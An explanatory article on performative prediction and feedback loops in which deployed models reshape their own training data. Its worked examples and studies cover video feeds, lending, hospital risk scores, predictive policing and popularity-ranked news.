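In general, let the average outcome be a + εθ, where ε is the strength of people's response, and let measurement add a constant bias b. Retraining sets the new prediction to a + b + εθ, which settles at

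θ = (a + b)/(1 − ε).

The bias moves the prediction by b/(1 − ε) and people's behaviour by εb/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.8 and b = 1, the prediction rises by 5 minutes, and 4 of those minutes are a real increase in viewing. Comparing the predictions with the records would reveal no error, because both average 15 minutes. Someone who timed the viewing independently would find an error of only 1 minute, and could easily overlook the 4 extra minutes of viewing it had caused.

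The result depends heavily on ε:

| Response ε | Change in prediction | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +5 | +4 |
| 0.5 | +2 | +1 |
| 0 | +1 | 0 |
| −0.5 | +0.67 | −0.33 |
| 1.2 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

A negative response dampens the error. When an app predicts a long journey, some drivers avoid the road, which shortens the journey and lowers the next prediction. With a positive response of ε = 1.2, the error in the prediction grows from 1 after one round to 2.2 after two and about 26 after ten. The response could not stay linear forever, if only because the feed would run out of other videos to replace.

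A single mistake is much less harmful than a constant bias. If the feed starts at 15 but the logging is correct, retraining moves the prediction back towards 10, because each round cuts the error by 20%. Random logging errors also do little damage, since they average out.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

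ε < γ/β.

Each constant describes a different part of the system:

- ε limits how strongly the population responds. If the parameters change by one unit, the data change by at most ε units, measured by the average distance one would have to move people's data to turn the old population into the new one.
- β limits how strongly a change in the data can pull on the model. Formally, it is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss changes as a person's data change.
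- γ measures how firmly the loss holds the model in place. It is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum, so a large γ means that shifted data move the best-fitting parameters only slightly.

Every round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the feed example, with squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 2, so the condition requires the response to be strictly between −1 and 1.

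Retraining can fail to settle if any of the assumptions is missing. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½ and 1 whenever it is lower. This could describe an app that predicts whether a side road will be jammed. If the app predicts a clear road, everyone takes it and jams it, but if the app predicts a jam, everyone stays away and the road is clear. Retraining makes the predictions alternate for ever, and no stable point exists.

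The theorem also does not cover most modern systems, because a neural network's loss does not curve upwards everywhere in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this requirement by modelling the population's data as depending on the network's predictions instead of its parameters.

Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that training on earlier snapshots of the data as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems than training on the latest alone. Suppose a road takes 44 − 1.2θ minutes when the app predicts θ, so that the stable prediction is 20. Retraining on only the latest data turns a prediction of 19 into 21.2, then 18.6, then 21.7, and the swings keep growing. Training on an equal mix of the last two snapshots brings the predictions to 20. In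 the feed example with ε = 1.2, the same mix would only slow the growth.

### Why a stable model can be a bad one

Convergence shows only that the model fits the data it has produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, in which nothing people hear challenges what they believe. An operator can check for stability using only data from the current model, but, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, checking for optimality would require knowing how the population would behave under every other model.

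Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, proved that the stable point can be the worst model available. In a simple version of their example, everyone's data equal 0.75θ and the loss is −θz + θ²/2, so the performative risk is −0.25θ². If θ can lie between −10 and 10, the best models are at the two ends, with a risk of −25, and the worst is the stable point, θ = 0, with a risk of 0. Each retraining picks the best model for the latest data, which multiplies θ by 0.75. An operator who starts at 10 therefore moves to 7.5, then 5.6, and approaches 0, with the risk rising at every update.

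This problem is artificial, and Perdomo and colleagues give a more reassuring result for weak responses. The distance between any stable point and any optimal point is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with a person's data. When people respond only weakly (small ε), a stable model is therefore close to the best one, unless L is large. In Miller and colleagues' example, L is so large that all the available models fall within this distance.

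The optimal point minimises the operator's prediction error, so it is not necessarily good for people either. Another example from Perdomo and colleagues, about a biased coin, can describe a school. Half the pupils are in group A and half in group B, and without predictions 70% of A and 30% of B would pass an exam. The model predicts a pass rate of 50% + θ for A and 50% − θ for B. Teachers expect more of pupils with good predictions, so each percentage point of θ raises A's pass rate by 0.2 percentage points and lowers B's by the same amount.

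The stable model predicts pass rates of 75% and 25%, and both predictions come true. The optimal model predicts 83% and 17%, but the actual rates are 77% and 23%. Its mean squared error is still lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because its predictions move the two groups' pass rates further apart, which makes individual results easier to predict. Group B's pass rate is lower under the optimal model (23%) than under the stable one (25%).

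### Self-fulfilling, self-defeating and strategic responses

A lender whose interest rates make its predictions self-fulfilling can misjudge risk when it replaces its model, because its records come from borrowers who were charged the old rates. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, calculated the resulting error for a linear effect, in which each point of predicted risk adds α points of real risk. The mean squared error rises by α² times the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions. If α is 0.3 and the new predictions typically differ from the old ones by 10 points, a forecast based on the old records will typically be off by 3 points.

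A forecast that a road will be empty can become wrong by sending everyone there, and drivers may not spread out even if they use different apps. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) reports that the routes suggested by different services overlapped by 68% to 97%. Those routes overlapped with the fastest routes calculated by a traffic simulator by an average of only 57%.

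Drivers can still benefit from such predictions. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021), a paper by a team at Google, used a simulation of Salt Lake City and found that users saved 6.5% of their travel time on average, and 12.5% if the app changed their route. Because the simulation used the light traffic of the Covid-19 pandemic, the team expects larger savings as congestion returns, but heavier traffic also leaves less room on the alternative roads.

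Strategic responses are deliberate attempts to get a better decision, and they often change what the model sees without changing the outcome it predicts. In Perdomo and colleagues' credit example, an applicant can change a feature x, such as the number of open credit lines, to x′ at a cost of (x′ − x)²/(2ε). If the model adds θ to the risk score for each unit of x, the applicant does best by choosing

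x′ = x − εθ.

With θ = 0.5 and ε = 2, everyone closes one credit line. Their scores improve by half a point, although they are no more likely to repay. If everyone responded by the same amount, the lender could correct for it.

Real people respond to a model much less consistently than perfectly calculating agents would. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) describes a field experiment by Björkegren and colleagues in Kenya, where an app rewarded participants if it predicted that they had a high income. Participants who saw the weights in the app's formula tended to change their behaviour in the direction it rewarded, but by very different amounts. Those with only vague information often changed theirs in the wrong direction. A lender that assumed perfectly calculating applicants would wrongly predict how both groups respond.

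People also try to influence recommendations. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports an online experiment in which participants changed their behaviour when they believed this would improve their recommendations. In a survey afterwards, about 47% clearly described doing this on the platforms they normally use, 28% said they did not, and the remaining answers were ambiguous. Some wanted to help the algorithm, and others wanted to hide information from it. This makes it harder to infer people's preferences from their behaviour, because someone may skip a song they like so that the app doesn't play more like it.

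### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A self-fulfilling prediction can do serious harm while looking like a success. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital trains a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with good predictions. Fast-growing tumours shorten survival, so patients with them no longer get radiotherapy, even though these tumours respond best to it. Without treatment these patients die sooner, which makes the model's predictions look accurate.

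Suppose the hospital has equal numbers of both kinds of patient, and radiotherapy raises survival from 30% to 50% for those with fast-growing tumours but has no effect on the others. The last column gives the AUC, a standard measure of how well a model separates survivors from patients who died. It is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

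| Rule | Survival, fast-growing | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, all | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 50% | 70% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Treat those with good predictions | 30% | 70% | 50% | 0.70 |

Out of every thousand patients, 100 more die within six months. The model still seems to have improved, because withholding treatment widens the gap between the two groups, which raises the AUC.

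A calibration check, which compares predicted rates with actual ones, would detect a problem at first, because the model predicts 50% survival for a group in which only 30% survive. After retraining, the check would no longer detect it. The new model would correctly predict 30% and 70%, but the hospital would keep treating the same patients, so the harmful rule would be a stable point.

A hospital that judges a model by its AUC can also make the opposite mistake and withdraw one that is helping to prevent heart attacks. If doctors give preventive treatment to patients with a 20% risk of a heart attack, and this lowers their risk to the 10% that other patients face, the predictions no longer distinguish patients who will have a heart attack from those who won't. With groups of equal size, the model's AUC drops from 0.60 to 0.50 while heart attacks fall by a third.

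Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after deployment, without being retrained, then deploying it achieved nothing useful, because it either changed no treatments or changed them only for patients for whom treatment makes no difference. Their proofs cover a simple setting, with a single yes-or-no characteristic and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. In their simulations, harmful self-fulfilling predictions appeared with ordinary-sized treatment effects, but the simulations don't measure how common the problem is in hospitals.

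Doctors do use predictions to decide whether to treat a patient. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point to scores for small cell lung cancer that help doctors avoid burdensome treatment for patients with a poor outlook. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of models that predict death, which can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. If the patient then dies, no one can tell from the records whether the patient would have died anyway or died because treatment was withdrawn.

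### How biased and accurate AI change people's judgement

In the examples so far, people respond to a decision or to a chance of reward. A model's output can also change how they judge things for themselves. Glickman and Sharot tested this in experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024).

In the first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it classified 65% of new groups as more sad.

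A second set of 50 people, who had shown no overall bias in a practice round, then worked with the network. On each of 300 trials they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. The answers they gave before seeing the network's became steadily more biased, and in the last block of trials 61% of them were "more sad". When people saw other people's answers instead, their bias did not grow significantly.

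The network enlarged the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias was 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same 3-point bias, it classified every group as more sad. If nothing in a picture helps to predict the answer, the best strategy is to always give the more common answer. Random errors in training data can therefore turn a slight bias into a large systematic error.

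People's beliefs about the source also mattered. When Glickman and Sharot presented the network's answers as another person's, participants reached only 55% in the last block. The second group's 61% is further from the truth than the 53% the network learned from, as expected in a loop that enlarges errors. But the researchers did not retrain the network on the second group's answers, so they observed only one turn of the loop.

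The same influence can improve people's judgement. In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, and worked with three simple algorithms in turn. After they worked with an accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. In a follow-up with only the accurate algorithm, people's average error fell by 3.6 points. They gave each estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so they were not just copying it.

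An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised people's estimates by about 2 points, and by about 5 in a longer follow-up. Retraining the algorithm on those people's answers would remove most of its error in the first round, because their estimates shifted by far less than 25 points. The faces experiment is more worrying because the network itself added to the error. Participants also thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had effects of about the same size.

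Glickman and Sharot then used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, which produced White men 85% of the time when prompted for pictures of a financial manager. They showed 100 participants six faces of different races and genders and asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. Participants chose a White man in 32% of trials before seeing the generated images and 38% afterwards. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such increase. The researchers do not know how long any of these effects last.

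### Feeds that change what people watch and believe

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on a large short-video platform that was meant to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted videos of celebrities urging viewers to sleep to a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and total use rose by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the promotion ended.

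According to Luo and colleagues, the feed had underestimated how much some users liked celebrities. It rarely showed them celebrity videos, so it collected too few reactions to correct the error. The campaign supplied the missing reactions, and the feed then recommended more celebrity content. On this account, the model changed more than the users did. The campaign could also have raised later viewing by giving users a new taste for celebrities, but the researchers argue that differences between users and changes in their feeds fit their explanation better. Either way, the feed's predictions improved, but the campaign failed to achieve its purpose.

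The best evidence of changed opinions comes from X. In a 2023 experiment reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased users' engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. Nearly 5,000 people took part, and views shifted on subjects including political priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

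Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after returning to the chronological feed. This could explain why earlier experiments that turned off the algorithm on Meta's platforms found no political effects. The feed influenced some opinions, but the researchers found no significant change in which party people identified with or in their hostility to the other side.

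The asymmetry also conflicts with the assumption, in the basic theory of performative prediction, that deploying the same model always produces the same data. On X, the data depend on which feed people used before. If an operator discovers a mistake and restores the old model, people may not return to their earlier behaviour.

The evidence that systems change what people want is less direct than the evidence that they change people's opinions. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review psychological research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. A feed that gets someone to pick cooking videos a few times could create a liking for them in this way, and would then seem to have predicted the person's taste correctly. Kanwal and Tran argue that designers should therefore examine how a system changes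 people's preferences over time, as well as how far it satisfies them.

### What simulations add

Researchers have used simulations to explore effects that would take years to measure. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant stores a picture M of its user's values V and updates it gradually:

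new M = M + λ(V − M),

where λ is the speed of learning. In each period the user's values move by α(M − V) towards the assistant's picture, and by w(E − V) towards E, the values that best suit current conditions. The full model adds the influence of friends and some random exploration.

Without those additions, the equations have a simple solution when conditions change at a steady speed v. The assistant's picture lags behind the user by v/λ, and the user lags behind conditions by

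(v/w) × (1 + α/λ).

If α is 0.1 and λ is 0.05, the assistant triples the user's lag. Its picture of the user's past self is accurate, and it does harm only by pulling the user back towards that self. An assistant that learns faster pulls the user back less. In the model, people use an assistant more when its picture of them is accurate, so they can go on trusting it while both fall behind. Tomašev and colleagues varied α and λ instead of estimating them from real users, so the model shows how values could become locked in but doesn't show that they will.

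People can also respond to a model by abandoning it. Brookings' *The human factor* (2024) describes a simulated community that gets medical advice from an AI system. Very accurate advice improved the community's health, but advice that was only slightly helpful could leave the community worse off, because disappointed users told their friends, who then stopped seeking or following the advice.

Such reactions can make it hard to judge a system from its existing users. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses how well a model's results for a sample carry over to the whole population when both groups react to its predictions. In the worst case, the people in the sample behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. An app could then appear accurate when tested on its current users but be wrong about new ones.

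## How a system's decisions shape the data it learns from

A model can mislead its operator even if nobody reacts to it. A lender's decisions determine whose repayments it sees, a police force's patrols determine where officers discover crime, and a feed's ranking determines what people can click. If the operator trains the next model on those records as though they described everyone, the old model's errors become part of the new one's training data.

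### Selective labels

Selective labels, or outcomes seen only for the people a system chose, also occur outside lending. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a court learns what a defendant would do on release only if it releases them.

A lender's decisions can leave it without repayment data for most applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the 2012 records of LendingClub, an American online lender, which contain 390,644 applications. The company made 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default, and rejected the other 337,277 applications. The default rate among borrowers was 16%. Among all applicants, it could have been from 2%, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, to 89%, if none would have. Lenders narrow this range by assuming that rejected applicants resemble borrowers with similar records. But LendingClub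 made no loans to people with credit scores below 660, who submitted 46% of the applications, so it had no similar borrowers to compare them with.

Selective labels can also make a random error permanent. Suppose a lender makes 50 loans in each of 100 occupations, all with a true default rate of 8%. It then stops lending to any occupation where more than 10% of the borrowers default. About 21 of the 100 will exceed that limit by chance alone. The lender keeps lending to the remaining 79, and its estimates for them settle near 8%. It collects no more data on the other 21, so its estimates for them stay at 12% or higher. Random errors that would have averaged out with more loans have become a systematic error against those occupations, which further years of lending will not remove.

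Retraining can make matters worse. In a small example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a decision-maker scores people by multiplying a characteristic x by a number θ, and accepts anyone whose score is at least zero. Only people with x = 1 are accepted, and all of them turn out well. No recorded outcome counts against giving them a higher score, so retraining pushes θ to the largest value allowed.

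The lack of outcomes for rejected people affects testing as well as training. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites research in which testing a lending model on approved applicants gave a misleading picture of its accuracy and fairness for all applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to compare groups using only accepted people, and considers using a second model to fill in the missing outcomes. If that model was also trained only on accepted people, it may be wrong about rejected people in the same way.

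### Patrols that follow past records

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out what happens when police go where they have found crime before. They reduced the problem to one officer and two areas, A and B, and represented the crime records as coloured balls in an urn:

1. For every incident on record, put a ball in the urn, red for area A and black for area B.
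2. Each day, draw a ball at random, put it back, and send the officer to the area of that colour.
3. If the officer discovers a crime there, add another ball of the same colour.

The goal is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime. The model makes this easier in one respect by assuming that an officer who visits an area discovers crime at the true rate.

Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate. The long-run share of patrols in area A is then a random draw from a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1, whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With 60 red and 40 black, area A ends up with about 60% of patrols, give or take 5 points, although it has half the crime. The extra patrols discover proportionally more incidents there, which keeps area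 A's share of the records at about 60%. If the officer chose where to go by tossing a coin, the new records would approach an even split.

Now suppose the daily chance of discovering a crime is λ_A = 10% in area A and λ_B = 11% in area B. Area A should get 10/21 of the patrols, or 47.6%. If it currently gets a share x, the probability that the next recorded incident comes from area A is

xλ_A / [xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B].

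When x is 50%, the formula gives 47.6%, which is correct. But when x reaches 47.6%, the formula gives 45.2%, so the share keeps falling. The formula leaves x unchanged only at 0% or 100%. Ensign and colleagues show that the urn ends at 0%, so every patrol eventually goes to area B because of a difference of one percentage point in crime.

The drift of patrols toward area B can be very slow. On the urn's average path, area A's recorded incidents grow as the 10/11th power of area B's. If both areas start with 100 recorded incidents, area A still gets about 45% of patrols when area B has 1,000, and 40% when area B has 10,000. The drift is faster when crime rates differ more, or when the system discards old records so that each new incident counts for more.

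Ensign and colleagues tested both conditions with data from Oakland, California. Kristian Lum and William Isaac had earlier used the same data to simulate PredPol, a commercial program that assumes each crime, like an earthquake, makes others nearby more likely for a while. The district with the most drug incidents on record had 609, and a randomly chosen district had 7. Yet the estimated number of people using drugs on a given day, based on health surveys, was only 1.6 times as high in the first district, so it should have received 61% of the patrols that the two shared. When 1% of the urn's balls were removed each day, the simulation eventually sent all the patrols to the first district.

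### Residents' reports

Police also learn about crime when residents call them, and those calls come from both areas wherever the officer happens to be. Let w be the weight the system gives to reports and 1 − w the weight it gives to officers' own discoveries, and suppose that residents report crime at the true rate. Let s be area A's true share of crime, and let

κ = w(λ_A + λ_B) / [(1 − w)(λ_B − λ_A)],

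which compares the pull of the reports with the pull of the feedback loop. The long-run share of patrols in area A is then

(1 + κ)/2 − √{[(1 + κ)/2]² − sκ}.

With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the formula gives:

| Weight on reports | Patrols in area A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 5% | 29.0% |
| 20% | 43.0% |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 100% (true share) | 47.6% |

Even a small weight on reports prevents the runaway, and a weight of 50% leaves an error of about one percentage point. The error is larger when the areas differ more. With crime rates of 10% and 20%, the same weight gives area A 27% of patrols instead of 33%. Ensign and colleagues regard this as a serious weakness, because directing patrols by data is only worth doing when areas differ.

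### Discounting by how often police visit

The loop arises because the system counts incidents without adjusting for how hard anyone looked for them. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the incidents police discover, with more discarded in areas they patrol often. If area A gets 90% of patrols and area B gets 10%, the system ignores 90% of the incidents officers discover in area A and 10% of those they discover in area B.

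Over 1,000 days, the officer would make 900 visits to area A and discover about 90 incidents, and make 100 visits to area B and discover about 11. The system would keep 9 of the 90 and 9.9 of the 11. The ratio of 9 to 9.9 equals the true ratio of 10 to 11, even though area A gets nine times as many visits. If x is the share of visits made to area A, and λ_A and λ_B are the average numbers of incidents discovered per visit, the expected daily additions are xλ_A(1 − x) for area A and (1 − x)λ_B·x for area B. Their ratio is λ_A to λ_B because x(1 − x) cancels.

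Instead of discarding incidents, the system can weight each one by the inverse of the probability that police would visit the area. Researchers used the same method, inverse probability weighting, to check the refugee placements. The few incidents recorded in a rarely visited area then get very large weights, and weighting cannot correct for missing data from an area that police never visit. Reports from residents do not need this adjustment, because they do not depend on where officers went.

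A police force can apply the correction without changing its prediction software, by filtering the software's input data. When Ensign and colleagues did this with PredPol in a simulated year in Oakland, its predictions fluctuated noisily around the correct ratio. Without the filter, the predictions varied wildly from run to run.

The correction removes the effect of how often officers visit an area, but not of what they do there. If officers record minor offences in area B twice as readily as in area A, the corrected system will treat area B as having 22% crime instead of 11%, and area A's share of patrols will settle at 31%.

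### The Baltimore simulation

The urn model is highly simplified, with only two areas and constant crime rates. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used real crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days of patrols, starting in January 2019. It compared PredPol with two versions of hot spot policing, an older method that sends officers to places with a high density of past crimes. One version used a month of records and the other a year or more.

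Each simulated officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood, so three officers together had an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³). The detected crimes went into the records that determined the next day's patrols. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times in each of eight settings, with 40 or 400 officers, with or without residents' reports, and with either all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

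Patrols became more unequal across neighbourhoods in all eight settings with PredPol, in six with the one-month hot spot method and in three with the longer-term one. This held whether the researchers measured the number of officers or the number relative to crime. But PredPol performed better at the start, and averaged over the 300 days, it detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings and had the most even patrols in six. By the last day, the longer-term hot spot method was detecting the most crime in six settings. A short trial would therefore favour PredPol, but a longer one might not.

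The gap between Black and White neighbourhoods did not grow steadily, as the urn would suggest. In some settings it shrank, because patrols were moving away from the group that started with more of them. Semsar and colleagues expect such a gap to reverse and widen again, though 300 days were too few to confirm this. Crime patterns also shift with the seasons, and residents' reports can then draw patrols to new places.

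In simulations, PredPol increasingly concentrated on Black neighbourhoods when it used data only on aggravated assaults. When it used data on all crimes, it moved towards White neighbourhoods in most settings, although Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most simulations. Lum and Isaac's finding that drug-crime patrols in Oakland kept returning to minority and low-income areas is therefore not a reliable guide to every city and type of crime.

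Neither simulation can show how strong the feedback loop is in a real police force. The Baltimore study treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened, so its baseline already includes any bias from earlier policing. It also assumes that every crime has the same 40% chance of being reported. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues in which districts where victims were less likely to report crimes got fewer predicted hot spots than they should have, even though the simulation used no data from patrols.

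The Baltimore study also assumes that patrols don't affect crime. If patrols deter it, recorded crime will fall in heavily patrolled areas, which weakens the loop. But officers may be more suspicious in places the software has marked as dangerous, which would strengthen the loop.

Evidence from real deployments is scarce. Brantingham, Mohler and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a PredPol-type model, in which either the algorithm or human analysts chose each day's 20 hot spots. The racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. This suggests that the algorithm was no more biased than the analysts over that period, but analysts who study past records can be part of the same feedback loop. The trial did not examine where patrols would concentrate after years of retraining.

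### Retraining on labels the model influenced

Selective labels leave gaps in the records. A model can also add wrong labels, as when it mistakenly predicts that a patient will die, doctors withdraw treatment because of the prediction, and the patient dies.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated how a model's errors can enter the data it is retrained on. They used the records of about 31,000 intensive care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. When the model wrongly predicted death, the simulation changed the patient's recorded outcome to death, with a probability that depended on how much doctors trusted the model. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

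A model's wrong predictions of death are hard to notice when doctors act on them and the patients die. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die with normal treatment, and the model predicts death for 70 of them and for 180 of the other 900. Its false positive rate, the share of survivors wrongly predicted to die, is 20%, and only 28% of its predictions of death are right. If doctors withhold normal treatment from all 250 patients predicted to die, and all of them die, every prediction of death will look right in the records. The records will also show 280 deaths instead of 100, so the next model trained on them will predict death far more often.

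In the simulation, the false positive rate started at 20% and kept rising as the researchers updated the model, while the AUC hardly changed. If every patient's predicted risk rises, their ranking can stay the same, and so can the AUC, but more survivors cross the threshold for a prediction of death. The researchers reset the threshold after each update to bring the false positive rate back to 20%, but they had to use records in which some false positives already counted as deaths.

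Several choices made the loop weaker:

- **Keeping old data.** Records from before the model's introduction contain no labels that it influenced. Retraining on the past year alone, which is good practice when hospitals change their procedures, was among the worst options.
- **Trusting the model less.** If doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement, fewer mistakes reached the records and the false positive rate rose more slowly.
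- **Discarding suspect cases.** Leaving out all patients for whom the model had predicted death worked almost as well as removing exactly the false labels, which a real hospital could not identify.

A follow-up study, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), found that large neural networks deteriorated faster than simple models when false positives were common, because they can fit the false labels more closely. The threshold with the best initial score, which is the one usually chosen, had a false positive rate of 19% and gave worse predictions in the long run than one with a rate of 9%. Updating more often did little harm if the hospital kept its old data, but considerable harm if it did not.

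Most of these results describe the worst case, in which doctors follow every prediction and errors always come true. They also cover errors in only one direction. Successful treatment has the opposite effect on the records, as in the example of heart attacks. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) shows that updating a risk score that already guides treatment can make its predicted risks wrong for this kind of reason.

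One model can also distort the data another learns from. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* gives the example of a model that helps doctors prevent sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Fewer patients then die, which skews the data for anyone who later trains a model to predict death. A hospital would have to record which models had influenced each patient's care to know which data it could still trust.

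### When models label data for their successors

People increasingly publish model-generated text, captions and tags, which developers collect to train later models. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) studied when this makes a bias grow. In their example, two-thirds of a set of pictures of female health workers are labelled "nurse" and one-third "doctor", and nothing in the pictures shows which is right. A model that always gives the most likely label will label every new picture "nurse". If the new pictures double the size of the set, 83% of its labels will be "nurse". A model that assigns labels at random in the original proportions would keep the figure at 67%.

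For the same reason, the face-judging network in Glickman and Sharot's experiment exaggerated people's slight bias. In this example, however, random labels would be right for only 56% of the pictures, compared with 67% for the most likely label.

Suppose that every round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model, and that each model exaggerates the bias in its training data by δ. Once the process settles, let b be the bias that the loop has added to the training data. The model's own bias is then b + δ, and its labels make up k/(m + k) of the data, so

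b = [k/(m + k)] × (b + δ), which gives b + δ = [(m + k)/m] × δ.

The formula is the same as for the feed with the logging error, except that the model's share of the labels replaces the strength of people's response. If models supply 80% of new labels, the original exaggeration can grow at most fivefold, and if they supply 50%, it can at most double. Taori and Hashimoto prove that this limit holds provided that δ does not increase as the dataset grows. The loop is stable as long as people keep adding labels, but a large δ can still make the limit useless.

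Their experiments show both outcomes. In a set of images, half of which showed dogs, the share that the model labelled as dogs rose over 90 rounds of retraining by only 0.8 percentage points when 80% of the labels came from the model, and by 0.3 points when 50% did. The model also became more accurate over those rounds because it had more data, so a developer would have had good reason to keep retraining it.

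In a second set, the researchers looked at activities such as cooking, where 70% of the people in the pictures were women. The first model labelled 90% as female. After 16 rounds, that figure rose to 97% when the model supplied 80% of the labels, and to 95% when it supplied 50%. For activities with a male majority, the labels became more male, so an average over all activities could hide much of the change.

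With text, the method of choosing words mattered most. When a small language model searched for the most probable way to continue a sentence, the average number of quotation marks in its output, a sign of repetitive writing, rose from 2.5 to 5.7. When it drew words at random from the likely ones, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. The search method exceeded the theoretical limit because it does not meet the conditions of the proof. All these experiments assume that people publish the model's output unedited. In practice, people choose and correct what they publish, which could reduce a bias or add to it.

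### Rankings that learn from their own clicks

A ranking that promotes whatever people click has the same problem as the police records, because people click more on what they see first. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe how items near the top get more clicks regardless of quality, which makes them look more relevant and keeps them near the top. If someone has never clicked on an item, the system can't tell whether they dislike it or have never seen it.

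*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) measured such a loop with real readers. In May and June 2025, the researchers showed 432 Americans lists of ten news articles in random order. Each list covered a single event, with articles from outlets ranging from the far left to the far right. An article was 1.09 times as likely to be clicked as an equally appealing one directly below it. Over nine places this compounds, so the top article was about 2.2 times as likely to be clicked as an equally appealing one at the bottom.

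An advantage of this size can preserve a chance lead between similar articles, but not a badly wrong ranking. If two articles are equally appealing, the one that happens to get ahead will receive 52% of the clicks and probably stay ahead. If the lower article is more than 9% more appealing, it will get more clicks despite its position and overtake the other. In a feed where readers never scroll beyond the first item, the lower article would get no clicks, and the wrong ranking could last as long as a mistake in the lender's records.

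The loop becomes stronger when the ranking gives some readers more weight than others. After clicking, 50% of readers on the extreme left and 47% on the extreme right said they would like or share the article, compared with 30% to 40% of everyone else. Suppose a platform gives an article 1 point for a click and 100 more for a like or share. A click from a reader on the extreme left is then worth 51 points on average, and a click from a reader with a 35% chance of liking or sharing is worth 36.

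D'Ignazi and colleagues tested this points system in a second experiment with 1,534 people, whose clicks changed the order that later participants saw. Half the lists were ordered by click counts alone and were the same for everyone. The other half used the points system and had separate rankings for left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers. Each of the 24 lists had about 253 interactions.

With separate rankings and points for reactions, left-wing and right-wing readers clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side and 15% to 20% less on centrist ones. Centrist readers' clicks did not change significantly. Clicks shifted because the separate rankings ordered the articles differently. Extreme-right articles had an average position of 7.7 in the shared ranking but 3.2 in the one for right-wing readers, where centrist articles fell from 2.4 to 5.5.

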